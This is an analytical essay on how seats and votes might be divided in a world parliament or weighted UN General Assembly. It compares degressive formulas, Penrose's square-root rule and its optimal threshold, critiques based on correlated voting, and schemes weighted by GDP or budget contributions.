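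Pukelsheim, a member of the group, later found a way round it. His *Composition of the European Parliament and degressive representation* (2024) reviews three proposals that the Parliament's constitutional affairs committee heard in February 2024. His own proposal, the Power Compromise, starts with four seats for each state. It then raises each state's population to a power and gives one seat for every 28,321 of the resulting units, rounding up. The calculation sets the power at whatever value gives the largest state exactly 96 seats, which was 0.8095 on the 2023 population figures. If the EU grew so much that Germany fell below 96 seats anyway, the power would become 1, and the formula would again be a base plus a proportional share.

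This answers the charge of arbitrariness only where a maximum number of seats is already set, as it is in the EU's treaty. A world parliament would have to negotiate a maximum for India, which would be much the same dispute as the one over the power in the formula.

Victoriano Ramírez González, who had also been at Cambridge, proposed a mixture. A tenth of a state's entitlement comes from an equal division of the house, half from a division by population, and four tenths from a division by the square root of population. With 27 states and 720 seats, the entitlement of a state with population p is

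720 × (0.1/27 + 0.5 × p/P + 0.4 × √p/R),

where P is the population of the whole EU and R is the sum of all the states' square roots. A final rounding step applies the minimum of 6 and the maximum of 96. Pukelsheim objects that the percentages invite dispute, since small states gain from a larger equal part, large states from a larger proportional part, and middle-sized states from a larger square-root part. His criticism is fair, but the mixture does have the advantage that anyone can see what is being traded for what.

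Müller made the most radical of the three proposals. He would distribute 676 seats among countries according to the square root of their population, with a minimum of 6 each, which would reduce Germany from 96 seats to 68. Another 75 would go to EU-wide party lists so that each party's total matched its share of the vote across Europe. In his simplified example, a party with 35 percent of the votes wins 56 national seats, while its rival wins 60 with 33 percent because it is stronger in small states. Of 20 extra seats, the first party then gets 9 and the second gets 1, for totals of 65 and 61. Small countries would stay over-represented, but parties would not gain extra seats overall by being strong in them. The method would be hard to copy in a world parliament until there are parties that people everywhere can vote for.

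The committee had no time to choose before the 2024 election. Governments had already settled the seats for 2024 to 2029 by negotiation, as they had every time before. Pukelsheim hoped the next Parliament would make the choice.

The choice of formula would have made little difference. The Power Compromise would have moved only seven seats compared with the negotiated result. Ramírez González's mixture would also have moved seven if it rounded fractions up, and six of those moves are the same. Słomczyński and Życzkowski had explained years earlier that once the minimum, the maximum and the size of the house are fixed, the formulas that meet the two conditions have little room to differ. None of the three is fixed for a world parliament. If negotiators agreed on the fewest seats for Tuvalu, the most for India and the total, they would settle much of the allocation before choosing a formula.

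### Population steps

The oldest detailed plan, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn's *World Peace through World Law* (1958), requires no algebra. Baratta, in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, describes it as a minimalist scheme for world government, meant to abolish war through changes to the UN Charter and complete disarmament. The world's people would elect the General Assembly, which would take over the main responsibility for peace and security.

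Clark and Sohn wanted to give every nation some representation, set a reasonable upper limit for the largest, and take only population into account. Lopez-Claros and colleagues report that they sorted the states into groups by size and gave every state in a group the same number of representatives. The four largest states (China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States) each had 30 of the assembly's 568 representatives, or 5.28 percent. The next eight had 15 each. Together these twelve had 2,186 million people in 1960 and 240 representatives, one for every 9.1 million. The other 87 independent members had 891 million people and 311 representatives, one for every 2.9 million. The remaining 17 representatives were presumably for colonies and trust territories, whose nearly 100 million people Clark and Sohn also wanted to include.

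Steps had advantages in 1960. Many countries had only rough population figures, but an error of several million did not change a country's number of seats if the country stayed in the same group. Steps also avoid quarrels over prestige, because China and India would have the same number of seats whichever had more people.

Lopez-Claros and colleagues updated the plan in 2020 for 193 members, as an alternative to the formula they prefer. They used fixed cut-offs and populations from 2017:

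| Population | Share of votes for each state | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Over 300 million | 5.277% | China, India, United States |
| 160 to 300 million | 2.639% | Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil |
| 70 to 160 million | 1.319% | Japan, Germany, Egypt |
| 40 to 70 million | 0.660% | United Kingdom, France, South Africa |
| 20 to 40 million | 0.528% | Canada, Poland |
| 10 to 20 million | 0.396% | Netherlands, Sweden |
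| 1 to 10 million | 0.264% | Switzerland, Liberia |

They describe the original plan as an early use of degressive proportionality. Their update meets the first condition but breaks the second, that a smaller country should have more votes per person than a larger one. The United States has 4.350 percent of the members' population and gets 5.277 percent of the votes, or 1.21 times its share. Indonesia has 3.526 percent of the population and gets 2.639 percent of the votes, or 0.75 times its share. An American would therefore count for 1.6 times as much as an Indonesian. Further down the table, Germany likewise gets 1.2 times its population share, while the smaller United Kingdom gets 0.75 times.

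Moving the cut-offs would only change which countries lose out. At any cut-off the votes jump while the population barely changes, so a state just above the line has fewer people per vote than a state just below it. Słomczyński and Życzkowski prove that a function that meets both conditions cannot have jumps. Steps are harmless only if no two states are close to a cut-off on opposite sides of it, which is very unlikely with 193 states and changing populations.

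The UN projects the United Kingdom's population, for example, at 69.9 million in 2026, just short of the 70 million threshold. A census that counted slightly more people would double its votes. A government in that position would have strong reason to count students, seasonal workers and citizens abroad, and its neighbours would have grounds to object.

Replacing the steps with sloping lines easily fixes this, because votes then rise gradually from one level to the next. Both conditions hold as long as the number of people per vote also rises from each joint between lines to the next. But the plan then needs exact populations again and is no simpler than a base plus a proportional share.

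### Do diminishing returns justify extra seats for small states?

So far the case for degressive formulas has mainly been that they are a political bargain small and large states could both accept. The European Parliament says that its larger states accept fewer seats out of solidarity. Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2012) go further in *Optimal Apportionment*, arguing that someone who cared equally about every person in the world, and not at all about states, would still choose a degressive rule.

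One argument for these formulas starts from how often people get the decisions they want. Under proportional weights, people in large countries win more often, because their country's votes settle the outcome more often. Suppose that each additional win matters less to people who already win a lot, just as an additional dollar matters less to the rich. Then moving a little voting weight from large countries to small ones shifts wins to people who value them more.

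In a simplified example, one country has 35 million people and three others have 10 million each. Every question is yes or no, everyone in a country agrees, and each country's opinion is like an independent coin toss. With votes in proportion to population, the large country has 35 out of 65 and decides everything. Its people always win, and the others win only when they agree with it, which is half the time. If the votes are instead 2, 1, 1 and 1, the large country loses only when all three small ones oppose it, which happens one time in eight.

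| | Votes 35, 10, 10, 10 | Votes 2, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| How often people in the large country win | 100% | 87.5% |
| How often people in a small country win | 50% | 62.5% |
| Total well-being if every win counts the same | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| Total well-being if it grows with the square root of the winning rate | 56.2 | 56.5 |

The totals are in millions of people, each multiplied by his or her well-being. The proportional rule is better if every win counts the same, but the degressive rule is slightly better if each additional win counts for less.

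Koriyama and colleagues prove that, in general, the best rule has a threshold of one half and gives a country with n people a weight proportional to n × ψ′(π). Here ψ(π) is the well-being of someone who wins with frequency π, and ψ′(π) is the rate at which well-being rises with π. People in larger countries win at least as often as people in smaller ones, so with diminishing returns ψ′ is no greater for them. Weight per person therefore never increases with population, which is the second condition. If returns do not diminish, the best weights are proportional to population. If only the worst-off person counts, the best rule is one vote per state. This argument is separate from the one for square-root weights, which depends on citizens of the same country having independent opinions.

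The premise about diminishing returns is plausible for a parliament that decides many unrelated matters of similar importance, but less plausible when decisions depend on each other. Koriyama and colleagues mention military sanctions that work only if a series of votes all go the same way, so the last win is worth more than the first. They propose treating linked votes as a single decision. That works if the links are visible in advance, but it does not address matters of very unequal importance. A country that wins nine votes on fishing rules and loses one on its own security has a winning rate of 90 percent but may feel that it has lost overall.

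They also assume that countries form their opinions independently of each other, and they admit that the result does not hold without something close to this. If several countries always agree, they act as one large country, and their people win more often than the size of each country would suggest. This would matter a great deal in a world parliament, because the EU's members agree on many things and the small island states agree on climate policy. Where small states regularly vote together and win, the argument gives no reason for extra seats and may count against them.

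The proof also concerns only decisions by simple majority between two options that are equally likely to be right, so it cannot show how seats should be divided in a parliament that requires a larger majority. Bummel would require three quarters or four fifths of the votes for binding global laws, at least at first, because he thinks a bare majority would not carry enough authority.

Even if every premise is granted, the formula justifies favouring small states much less than the seat plans do. With coin-toss opinions, everyone wins between half the time and always, so the advantage per person of the smallest country over the largest cannot exceed ψ′ at one half divided by ψ′ at one. This limit is 1.41 for the square-root curve in the example and 2 for a logarithmic curve, which economists often use for income. In Bummel's house a French person has 1.4 times the representation of an Indian,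 about the most the square-root curve allows. A Singaporean has 6.4 times as much, and a Tuvaluan 4,000 times. To justify the last figure, one more win would have to be worth at least 4,000 times as much to someone who wins half the time as to someone who always wins.

So diminishing returns may justify somewhat smaller shares for India and China, but not two seats for Tuvalu. The better reasons for a guaranteed minimum concern what delegates do apart from voting. Bummel wants each country's opposition to be present as well as its government. Müller argues that members of the European Parliament connect it with public debate at home, and that a small country needs several members for all its main parties to have that connection. Like the argument from diversity, these reasons support a seat and the right to speak more than they support extra votes.

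## The square-root rule: its proof and its assumptions

In 1946, while governments were still discussing the design of the United Nations, the British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose published a justification for square-root weights that does not depend on diminishing returns or on any wish to favour small states. He imagined that the citizens of each state vote on a proposal at home, and that one representative then casts all of the state's votes for the side that won there. He wanted every citizen in the world to have the same chance of deciding the final result, and he showed that weights in proportion to population would not achieve this. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2012) traces informal versions of the problem to Luther Martin, a delegate to the convention that drafted the American constitution in 1787.

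### Penrose's derivation

A citizen decides the final result only if her vote settles the national result and her state's vote then settles the result in the assembly. Her voting power is one of these chances multiplied by the other. To find the chance of settling the national result, Penrose assumed that everyone votes yes or no independently, as if by tossing a fair coin. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2012), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, give the steps:

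1. Take a state with N voters, where N is an odd number, and write N as 2j + 1. One citizen's vote settles the result only if the other 2j voters split evenly, with j on each side.
2. The other voters can vote in 2²ʲ equally likely ways. Of these, (2j)! / (j! × j!) are even splits, where j! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to j.
3. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance. With 3 voters it is 2 out of 4, or 50 percent. With 5 voters it is 6 out of 16, or 37.5 percent, and with 101 voters it is 8.0 percent.
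4. For large numbers, Stirling's approximation, n! ≈ √(2πn) × (n/e)ⁿ, reduces the result to 1/√(πj), which is almost exactly √(2/(πN)).

The chance shrinks as the population grows, but more slowly than the population does. It is 1 in 1,253 among a million voters and 1 in 12,533 among a hundred million. A state with a hundred times the population therefore needs ten times the voting power in the assembly to give its citizens equal influence. For the sample states the figures are:

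| State | Chance that one citizen decides the national result | Voting power the state needs (Tuvalu = 1) | Share of all votes under square-root weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1 in 48,200 | 397 | 4.62% |
| China | 1 in 47,100 | 388 | 4.52% |
| United States | 1 in 23,400 | 193 | 2.24% |
| Nigeria | 1 in 19,500 | 161 | 1.87% |
| France | 1 in 10,200 | 84 | 0.98% |
| Singapore | 1 in 3,050 | 25 | 0.29% |
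| Tuvalu | 1 in 121 | 1 | 0.012% |

The table counts everyone as a voter. This doesn't affect the ratios if adults make up the same share of the population everywhere, but it gives Nigeria slightly too much weight because a large share of its people are children.

*On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) describes another route by which Penrose reached the square root. When a representative votes yes for a whole country, the citizens who wanted no cancel out an equal number who wanted yes, so the representative speaks only for the margin between the two sides. If each citizen voted by tossing a coin, that margin would average √(2N/π) in a country of N people, or about 30,700 for India's 1.48 billion. A weight proportional to population counts all 1.48 billion as if they were on the winning side.

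Życzkowski and Słomczyński use an imaginary union of 100 million people to show how weights proportional to population can pass a proposal that most people oppose. Three states have 1 million people each, three have 16 million each and one has 49 million. Two thirds of the people in each of the smallest states support the proposal, as do 25 million in the largest state and a quarter of the people in each of the middle three, which makes 39 million supporters in all. With weights proportional to population, the proposal passes by 52 votes to 48. With square-root weights, each small state has 1 vote, each middle state has 4 and the largest has 7, and the proposal fails with 10 votes out of 22.

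No set of weights always prevents such results. *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) describes a union of two states with 36 million and 4 million people, where 19 million in the large state favour a proposal and everyone else opposes it. The proposal passes with weights of 36 and 4, and also with the square-root weights of 6 and 2, although 21 of the 40 million people oppose it. The claim for the square root is only that it minimises the average number of people on the losing side, assuming coin-toss voters and a threshold of one half.

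### The threshold that makes power match weight

Penrose's result specifies how much voting power each state should have, but a treaty can only assign votes. The two differed in the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. From 1958 to 1972, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 votes. Luxembourg had a quarter of Germany's votes with about one two-hundredth of Germany's population, yet it had no voting power. The other five states all had even numbers of votes, so they could never reach exactly 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the outcome.

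People seem to respond to power of this kind when they bargain. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which subjects who held blocks of votes traded support in supervised chat rooms. Two standard measures of voting power reflected each block's political power, but its share of the votes did not.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński's solution is to give states square-root weights and then look for a threshold at which each state's share of voting power equals its share of the votes. In 2004 they computed the ratio of power to weight for all 25 EU members at many thresholds. Raising the threshold reduced the power of large states and increased that of small ones, and the 25 curves crossed at almost the same point, a threshold of 62 percent.

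Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2007), in *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*, explain why such a point exists. If every state votes like a coin, the total weight in favour varies around one half, and with many states it roughly follows a bell curve. A state with weight w is decisive when the other states' yes votes fall short of the threshold by no more than w. Its voting power is thus the area under the curve over a strip of width w. If the curve is nearly a straight line there, a strip twice as wide has twice the area, so power is proportional to weight. A bell curve bends strongly at its peak and is straightest one standard deviation away from it. Putting the threshold at that point gives

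threshold = ½ × (1 + √(total population) / (sum of the square roots of all the states' populations)).

For the 27 members that the EU had in 2007, the formula gives a quota of 61.6 percent, and a direct computer search gives 61.5 percent. Members' voting weight and power match very closely. In Słomczyński and Życzkowski's *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, Germany has 9.55 percent of the votes and 9.54 percent of the power, and Malta has 0.66 percent of both.

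The press named the proposal the Jagiellonian Compromise, after its authors' university in Kraków. Poland's president and prime minister argued for the square-root rule in the negotiations over the EU's Lisbon Treaty in 2007. Poland stood to gain from it. Under the draft European constitution, Poland would have had 5.9 percent of the voting power and Germany 11.9 percent. The compromise would have given Poland 6.5 percent and Germany 9.5 percent. The EU chose instead to count states and population separately.

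The formula needs every state's population, so Życzkowski and Słomczyński later averaged it over random populations. This leaves an approximation that depends only on the number of states, M:

threshold ≈ ½ + 1/√(πM).

It gives 60.9 percent for 27 states and 54.1 percent for 193. With the actual 2026 populations of the UN's members, the full formula gives 55.5 percent. This is higher than 54.1 percent because the world's population is more concentrated in a few states than the random populations were.

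The method works only if no state has too large a share of the total population. India, with 17.9 percent, might look too big, but Germany had 17 percent of the population of the 27 EU members in the table above. The same bell-curve method, with India and China treated separately because of their size, gives these results for a General Assembly with square-root weights:

| Threshold | India's power per vote (Singapore = 1) | Chance that a proposal passes if states vote like coins |
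|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.07 | 50% |
| 54.1% | 1.03 | 23% |
| 55.5% | 1.00 | 16% |
| 66.7% | 0.59 | under 0.1% |

At 55.5 percent, India's vote is decisive about one time in five and Tuvalu's about one time in 1,900. Multiplying these figures by the chances in the earlier table gives an Indian and a Tuvaluan the same chance of deciding the final result, about 1 in 233,000, as Penrose wanted.

A two-thirds threshold, which the UN Charter sets for important decisions, would undo much of this. Indians would have only about three fifths of the influence of Singaporeans, and the imbalance would be worse at the three quarters or four fifths that Bummel suggests for binding global laws. A simple majority distorts influence much less and keeps the number of people on the losing side lowest, so there is a good case for using it and accepting that Indians have 7 percent too much influence.

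### As a formula for seats

A parliament can also divide its seats in proportion to the square roots of states' populations, but the smallest states could still get none. In a house of 800, India's share would be 36.9 seats, China's 36.1, the United States' 18.0, Nigeria's 15.0, France's 7.9, Singapore's 2.3 and Tuvalu's 0.09. If the house rounded shares to the nearest whole number, a state would need about 270,000 people to get a seat. The twenty least populous members, from São Tomé and Príncipe down, have fewer and would get none. Tuvalu would get a seat only if the house had at least about 4,300.

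This is a much smaller problem than in a strictly proportional house, where 69 states with 95 million people have no seat. The 20 states affected here together have 1.8 million people, and giving each of them one seat would take only 2.5 percent of the house. The alternative, letting delegations cast fractions of a vote, would be easy in the General Assembly but awkward in a parliament of individual members.

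In 1987 the International Network for a UN Second Assembly (INFUSA) proposed the square-root rule for a new UN assembly. INFUSA described it as more than a pragmatic compromise between ignoring population and following it exactly, because Penrose had shown that it gives every voter in the world equal influence.

No major political body has adopted the rule. Słomczyński and Życzkowski list a few smaller organizations that have used it, including the International Genetics Federation, the International Mycological Association and the World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for democratic world institutions. Researchers also use the rule to assess existing bodies. Gould and Rablen study the UN Security Council under several assumptions about how far states' preferences agree. They calculate that, country by country, the United Kingdom has 21.3 times its fair representation and China 3.8 times.

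### If delegates can split

INFUSA's claim of equal influence is true only under bloc voting. In an elected house, people who disagree with most of their compatriots can elect their own delegates. If every delegation divides as its people do, the vote in the house matches the vote of the world's population only when seats are proportional to population. Square-root seats would then distort the result, since each Indian delegate would represent 40 million people and each Singaporean delegate 2.5 million.

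The square-root rule is therefore a rule for governments, and it suits a General Assembly with weighted votes much better than a parliament. In an elected parliament, it might suit a delegation that votes as its government instructs, but it would greatly under-represent a country whose delegates vote freely. A treaty could hardly give these two kinds of country different formulas, because it would have to predict how their delegates will behave.

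### If compatriots think alike

Even where bloc voting is certain, the derivation assumes that citizens make up their minds independently. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this assumption against elections in the United States and Europe and rejected it. A vote is decisive only in a tie, so the chance of casting a decisive vote depends on how often results come very close to 50 percent. If citizens voted as if by independent coin tosses, close results would be far more common in large electorates than in small ones. With 100 million voters, the yes share would typically be within 0.005 percentage points of one half.

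Real elections have much larger margins than coin-toss voters would produce. In the American presidential election of 2000, one of the closest in the country's history, Al Gore received about 540,000 more votes than George W. Bush, out of 101 million cast for the two. If those voters had tossed coins, the average margin would have been about 8,000.

If results vary about as much in large electorates as in small ones, the chance of deciding an election falls in proportion to the number of voters rather than to its square root. Gelman and colleagues found that this is approximately what happens. Their data suggest weights in proportion to population raised to the power 0.9, so they conclude that proportional weights are "basically fair" and that square-root weights are unfair to people in large states. With a power of 0.9, India would need 144 times as many votes as Singapore, compared with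 16 times under the square-root rule and 250 times under strict proportionality.

A little shared opinion is enough to produce this effect. Suppose that people in a country still decide separately, but all have the same chance of voting yes, which varies between proposals with an average of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points. Some proposals then appeal to 45 percent of the country and others to 55. An Indian's chance of deciding the national result drops from 1 in 48,200 to 1 in 185 million, and a Singaporean's from 1 in 3,050 to 1 in 740,000. The Singaporean's chance was 16 times the Indian's and is now 250 times, which is the ratio of the two populations. India would need 250 times Singapore's voting power to make up for the difference. Gelman and colleagues mention a model of this kind and consider it still too simple for real elections, but it shows how much the square-root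 rule depends on the assumption that people vote as if by tossing a coin.

The spread of results could also shrink as population grows, but more slowly than it would if votes were coin tosses. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) discusses models in which the spread shrinks at other rates. If it falls with the 0.1 power of population, for example, the fair weight rises with the 0.9 power.

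The evidence comes from contests between parties and candidates in rich democracies, and nobody has held enough worldwide votes on proposals to test the law directly. This gap in the evidence probably does not help the square-root rule much. Parties adjust their programmes to stay near half of the vote, which should make their contests unusually close. A proposal for a global carbon tax has no such mechanism and could easily win 80 percent in one country and 20 percent in another.

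In *On the Weights of Nations* (2006), Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson give a simple way to tell when each formula is right. They aim to make people as well off as possible in total, so a state's weight should reflect how many more of its people gain than lose, on average, when its representative gets his or her way. They divide each country into blocs whose members always agree and which decide independently of one another.

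If blocs have the same size everywhere, say a village of 1,000 people, a larger country has more of them, so their disagreements cancel out more fully and the average margin grows with the square root of population. If every country has the same number of blocs, a larger country has larger blocs, and the margin grows in proportion to population. With 100 blocs in each country, the average margin is about 8 percent of the population, which is 118 million people in India and 470,000 in Singapore.

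Whether square-root or proportional weights are closer to correct depends on what divides people. Villages and families are no bigger in populous countries than in small ones, but parties, religions, regions and the audiences of national media mostly are. These larger groups are likely to matter more on questions that a world body would decide, so proportional weights seem closer to correct.

The same switch occurs when the assembly decides how much to do, not only whether to do it. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel let each citizen prefer some point on a scale, such as a tax rate. Each representative takes the position of their country's median citizen, and the assembly adopts the position of its weighted median representative. A citizen's preference is the sum of a personal component and a national component shared by all compatriots. If the personal components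 have variance G and the national ones variance H, the position of a representative of N citizens has variance of about πG/(2N) + H.

Without the national component, a large country's representative tends to be closer to the centre, which already gives the country more influence, so weighting by the square root of population is enough. But the first term is tiny for any real country. It is about G divided by 3.8 million for Singapore and G divided by 940 million for India. If H is much larger than that, all representatives are about equally likely to be near the centre, and only weights proportional to population give citizens equal influence.

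If the standard deviation of national opinions is only 1 percent of that of personal ones, India's fair weight is almost exactly 250 times Singapore's. For India and Tuvalu, which is so small that its representative's position still varies a good deal by chance, the fair ratio is about 96,000 to 1, compared with 397 to 1 under the square-root rule. In the paper's simulations for the American states and the EU, square-root weights likewise stopped being the best choice almost as soon as the states began to differ.

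Another weakness of their square-root result is that it holds only for a threshold of one half, while the proportional result also holds for higher thresholds. So an assembly that decides on amounts by a larger majority cannot rely on the square-root result, even if its citizens' opinions are completely independent.

Alliances between states are a problem here too. Under square-root weights, the 27 members of the EU would have 11.0 percent of the votes and India 4.6 percent. If the EU governments usually agreed, Europeans would have far more influence than the formula is meant to give them.

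### The case for ignoring what we know

Defenders of the rule know that real voters do not decide by tossing coins. Życzkowski and Słomczyński call their approach normative rather than descriptive, meaning that it measures the influence the rules give people, whatever their opinions. Because a constitution may last for generations, long after today's alliances and divisions have changed, its drafters should, on this view, choose weights from behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing one's own place under them.

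Życzkowski and Słomczyński also have practical reasons. Correlations between voters differ from one issue to the next and change over time, and they doubt that anyone can easily design a rival system that accounts for them properly. They also cite an argument by the mathematician Werner Kirsch that such correlations tend to weaken over time. If so, the coin toss would become a better approximation.

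One way to judge voting weights is by how far the assembly's vote differs, on average, from a referendum of the whole population. *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters* (2021) points out that no weights keep this difference small for every possible pattern of opinion, so the designer has to assume which patterns are likely. Districts of equal population, like Monbiot's, would avoid the need for this assumption, but *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (2021) considers it very unlikely that sovereign countries would accept them.

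Instead of assuming that compatriots vote independently, one could measure how closely they agree. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) develops methods for estimating how strongly the members of a group influence each other's votes, and relates these estimates to the best weights for an assembly. But if a treaty set weights this way, a country whose people nearly always agree would get more votes than an equally large country with a lively opposition, because its margins are larger. A government could then gain votes by suppressing dissent. Defenders of the square-root rule are right that a constitution should not set weights by measuring opinion country by country.

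But that does not justify the coin toss. People choosing voting rules behind a veil of ignorance do not know whether Nigerians will favour a proposal, or which countries will be allies in 50 years. They do know that people in one country share a government, an economy and much of their news, so compatriots will agree with each other more often than chance would produce. Kurz, Maaser and Napel use a model that is consistent with the veil, because it treats all countries alike and assumes nothing about which side any of them will take. They still get nearly proportional weights as soon as compatriots have a little in common. They accept that there may be moral reasons to ignore shared national opinion, but warn that assuming complete independence needs special justification, because even a slight departure from it changes the result.

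They also suggest that a union could use different weights for different subjects. Square-root weights might suit competition policy, where countries differ little or unpredictably, and proportional weights might suit farming and fishing, where a country's land and coastline give its people lasting common interests. A world assembly could do the same, but its members would have to agree on which subject each proposal belongs to. Governments would fight hard over that choice, since India, for example, would have 4.6 percent of the votes under square-root weights and 17.9 percent under proportional weights.

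## Counting economic size and budget contributions

The formulas so far count people, states or a mixture of the two. None gives a country more votes for being rich or for contributing more to the budget. In 2003 the United States, Japan and Germany together paid over half of the UN's regular budget and had three votes out of 191.

Schwartzberg (2004), in *Revitalizing the United Nations*, proposed a voting weight for the General Assembly that takes payments into account. Each state's weight is the average of three percentages:

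W = (P + C + M) / 3

P is the state's share of the population of all members. C is its share of the contributions actually paid to the UN's regular budget. M is its share of the membership, currently 1/193, or 0.518 percent, for every state.

With the figures he used, the United States had a weight of (4.672 + 22.000 + 0.524) / 3, or 9.07 percent, and China had (20.981 + 1.512 + 0.524) / 3, or 7.67 percent. The smallest states had almost nothing in the first two terms, so their weight was little more than a third of M, about 0.17 percent.

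Of the 191 members at the time, 158 would have lost voting power, and their combined share of the votes would have dropped from 83 to 38 percent. Schwartzberg argued that they should accept the change anyway, because they would have more influence with a smaller share of the votes in an assembly with real powers than with a large majority in one with almost none.

The same formula can divide seats. Oughton, in *Main Points of Professor Joseph Schwartzberg's Transforming the United Nations System*, describes a world parliamentary assembly of 564 members in which the United States has 57 seats, China 55, India 39 and Japan 20, while 114 countries have one each. No country is left out, because the formula divides a third of the votes equally among 193 states. In a house of 579 or more members, this equal share alone would give Tuvalu a full seat.

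### The 2020 version

Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff kept Schwartzberg's formula but replaced the budget share with a share of world GDP. Lopez-Claros and colleagues measure GDP in two ways, at market exchange rates and at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for differences in prices, and take the average. With figures for 2017, China's weight is (18.515 + 16.947 + 0.518) / 3, or 11.99 percent. For a selection of states:

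| State | P | C | M | Weight | Weight ÷ population share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.515% | 16.947% | 0.518% | 11.99% | 0.65 |
| United States | 4.350% | 19.981% | 0.518% | 8.28% | 1.90 |
| India | 17.885% | 5.404% | 0.518% | 7.94% | 0.44 |
| France | 0.896% | 2.765% | 0.518% | 1.39% | 1.55 |
| Nigeria | 2.549% | 0.683% | 0.518% | 1.25% | 0.49 |
| Liberia | 0.063% | 0.004% | 0.518% | 0.20% | 3.1 |

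Under this formula, an American counts for 4.3 times as much as an Indian. France has about a third of Nigeria's population but gets more votes, so the formula breaks even the first condition of degressive proportionality, that a smaller state never gets more votes than a larger one. The G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada) have 10.2 percent of the population and 17.5 percent of the votes.

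Singapore also does well. It has 1/41 of Nigeria's population, but its total income is nearly half of Nigeria's after adjusting for price differences, and a larger proportion at market exchange rates. It would therefore get more than half as many votes as Nigeria in the economic third of the formula.

### Which measure of the economy?

The average Indian's income in 2017 was $1,976 at the market exchange rate, but it bought as much in India as $7,194 would have bought in the United States. Lopez-Claros and colleagues average the two measures partly to reassure developing countries that the formula is not biased against them. They also calculated the weights with the UN's assessed contributions for 2019 to 2021 in place of GDP. Splitting their GDP average into its two parts gives the approximate figures in the first two rows:

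| Economic measure used for C | China | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | about 11.4% | about 9.8% | about 7.2% |
| GDP at PPP | about 12.5% | about 6.8% | about 8.6% |
| Average of the two | 11.99% | 8.28% | 7.94% |
| Assessed UN contributions | 10.35% | 8.96% | 6.41% |

India has more votes than the United States if the formula uses PPP alone, and fewer on any of the other measures. It does worst with assessed contributions because the UN reduces the bills of poorer countries. India's assessment was 0.8 percent of the budget, although its economy was over 3 percent of the world's at market rates.

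Schwartzberg's original version of the economic term rewards countries for paying their UN contributions. If the United States withheld its whole contribution, its weight on the figures in the last row would fall from 8.96 to 1.62 percent, which is less than Brazil's. He saw this as a useful penalty for a country that uses its dues to put pressure on the UN. The GDP version has no such penalty, and it counts India as 5.4 percent of the world economy even though India would provide only about 3.3 percent of the revenue from a flat tax on national income at market rates.

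Schwartzberg wanted a flat tax of that kind, at 0.1 percent of each country's national product. By his 2004 figures, it would have raised the American weight from 9.07 to 11.72 percent, because the United States had about 30 percent of world output but paid only 22 percent of the budget. He thought Americans would resent paying "a mere 0.1%" of their national product less than paying 22 percent of the budget, although the tax would take far more money.

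Weights based on money can change fast. China's assessed share of the budget rose from 1.5 percent in 2003 to 12.0 percent for 2019 to 2021. Over the same period, Japan's weight under the original formula would have fallen from 7.3 to 3.6 percent.

The 2017 populations are out of date too. Updating them to 2026 without updating GDP lowers China's weight to 11.5 percent, while the United States stays at 8.2 percent and India at 7.9. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) puts China's share of world GDP at market rates in 2024 at 17.7 percent, which would give it a weight of 11.8 percent, compared with about 11.4 on the 2017 figures for the same measure.

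### Doubts about the equal share

Lopez-Claros and colleagues argue that M, which gives every state the same third of its present vote, is hard to reconcile with treating everyone by the same criteria. They keep it mainly for political reasons, because most states are small and two thirds of all states must ratify a change to the Charter. They say M could entice small countries to agree, and they describe the whole formula as transitional.

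M also has the advantage of preventing China, the United States and India from blocking, by themselves, decisions that need a two-thirds majority. Together they have 28.2 percent of the votes with M in the formula, but they would have 41.5 percent if the formula were simply the average of P and C.

M also keeps some of the reward states get for splitting up, so a united EU would lose 4.5 percent of all votes. Schwartzberg would let states that unite keep their separate weights for up to fifteen years. The Soviet Union's three seats in the General Assembly, counting those of Ukraine and Belarus, are a loose precedent.

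He expected M to matter less over time. After about fifteen years the Assembly might double the weight of population and money, and after another fifteen it might make population the largest term. With the 2017 figures, the results would be:

| Formula | China | United States | India | France | Nigeria | Smallest states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (P + C + M) / 3 | 11.99% | 8.28% | 7.94% | 1.39% | 1.25% | 0.17% |
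| (2P + 2C + M) / 5 | 14.29% | 9.84% | 9.42% | 1.57% | 1.40% | 0.10% |
| (3P + 2C + M) / 6 | 14.99% | 8.92% | 10.83% | 1.46% | 1.59% | 0.09% |

The last formula puts India ahead of the United States and Nigeria ahead of France. But under both later formulas the three largest states have just over a third of the votes, enough for a joint veto.

The Assembly would probably never get that far. Schwartzberg wanted it to revise the formula by a two-thirds vote, without another Charter amendment. A state loses from the first revision if P + C is less than 2M, the same condition as for losing from the original reform. If populations and contributions stayed as they were, the same 158 states would lose twice. They would have 38 percent of the votes, enough to block the revision if nearly all of them voted against it. Small states that accepted the original formula as a compromise could therefore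 keep it in place permanently.

### The IMF and the World Bank

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have weighted votes by money since their founding in 1944. Each IMF member must pay in a quota, measured in special drawing rights (SDRs), the IMF's unit of account. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Beijing Review (2010) put that number at 250 at the time. Since 2011, basic votes have instead made up about 5.5 percent of all votes, or roughly 1,450 per member. In Schwartzberg's formula, the equal part is a third of all votes, six times the IMF's share.

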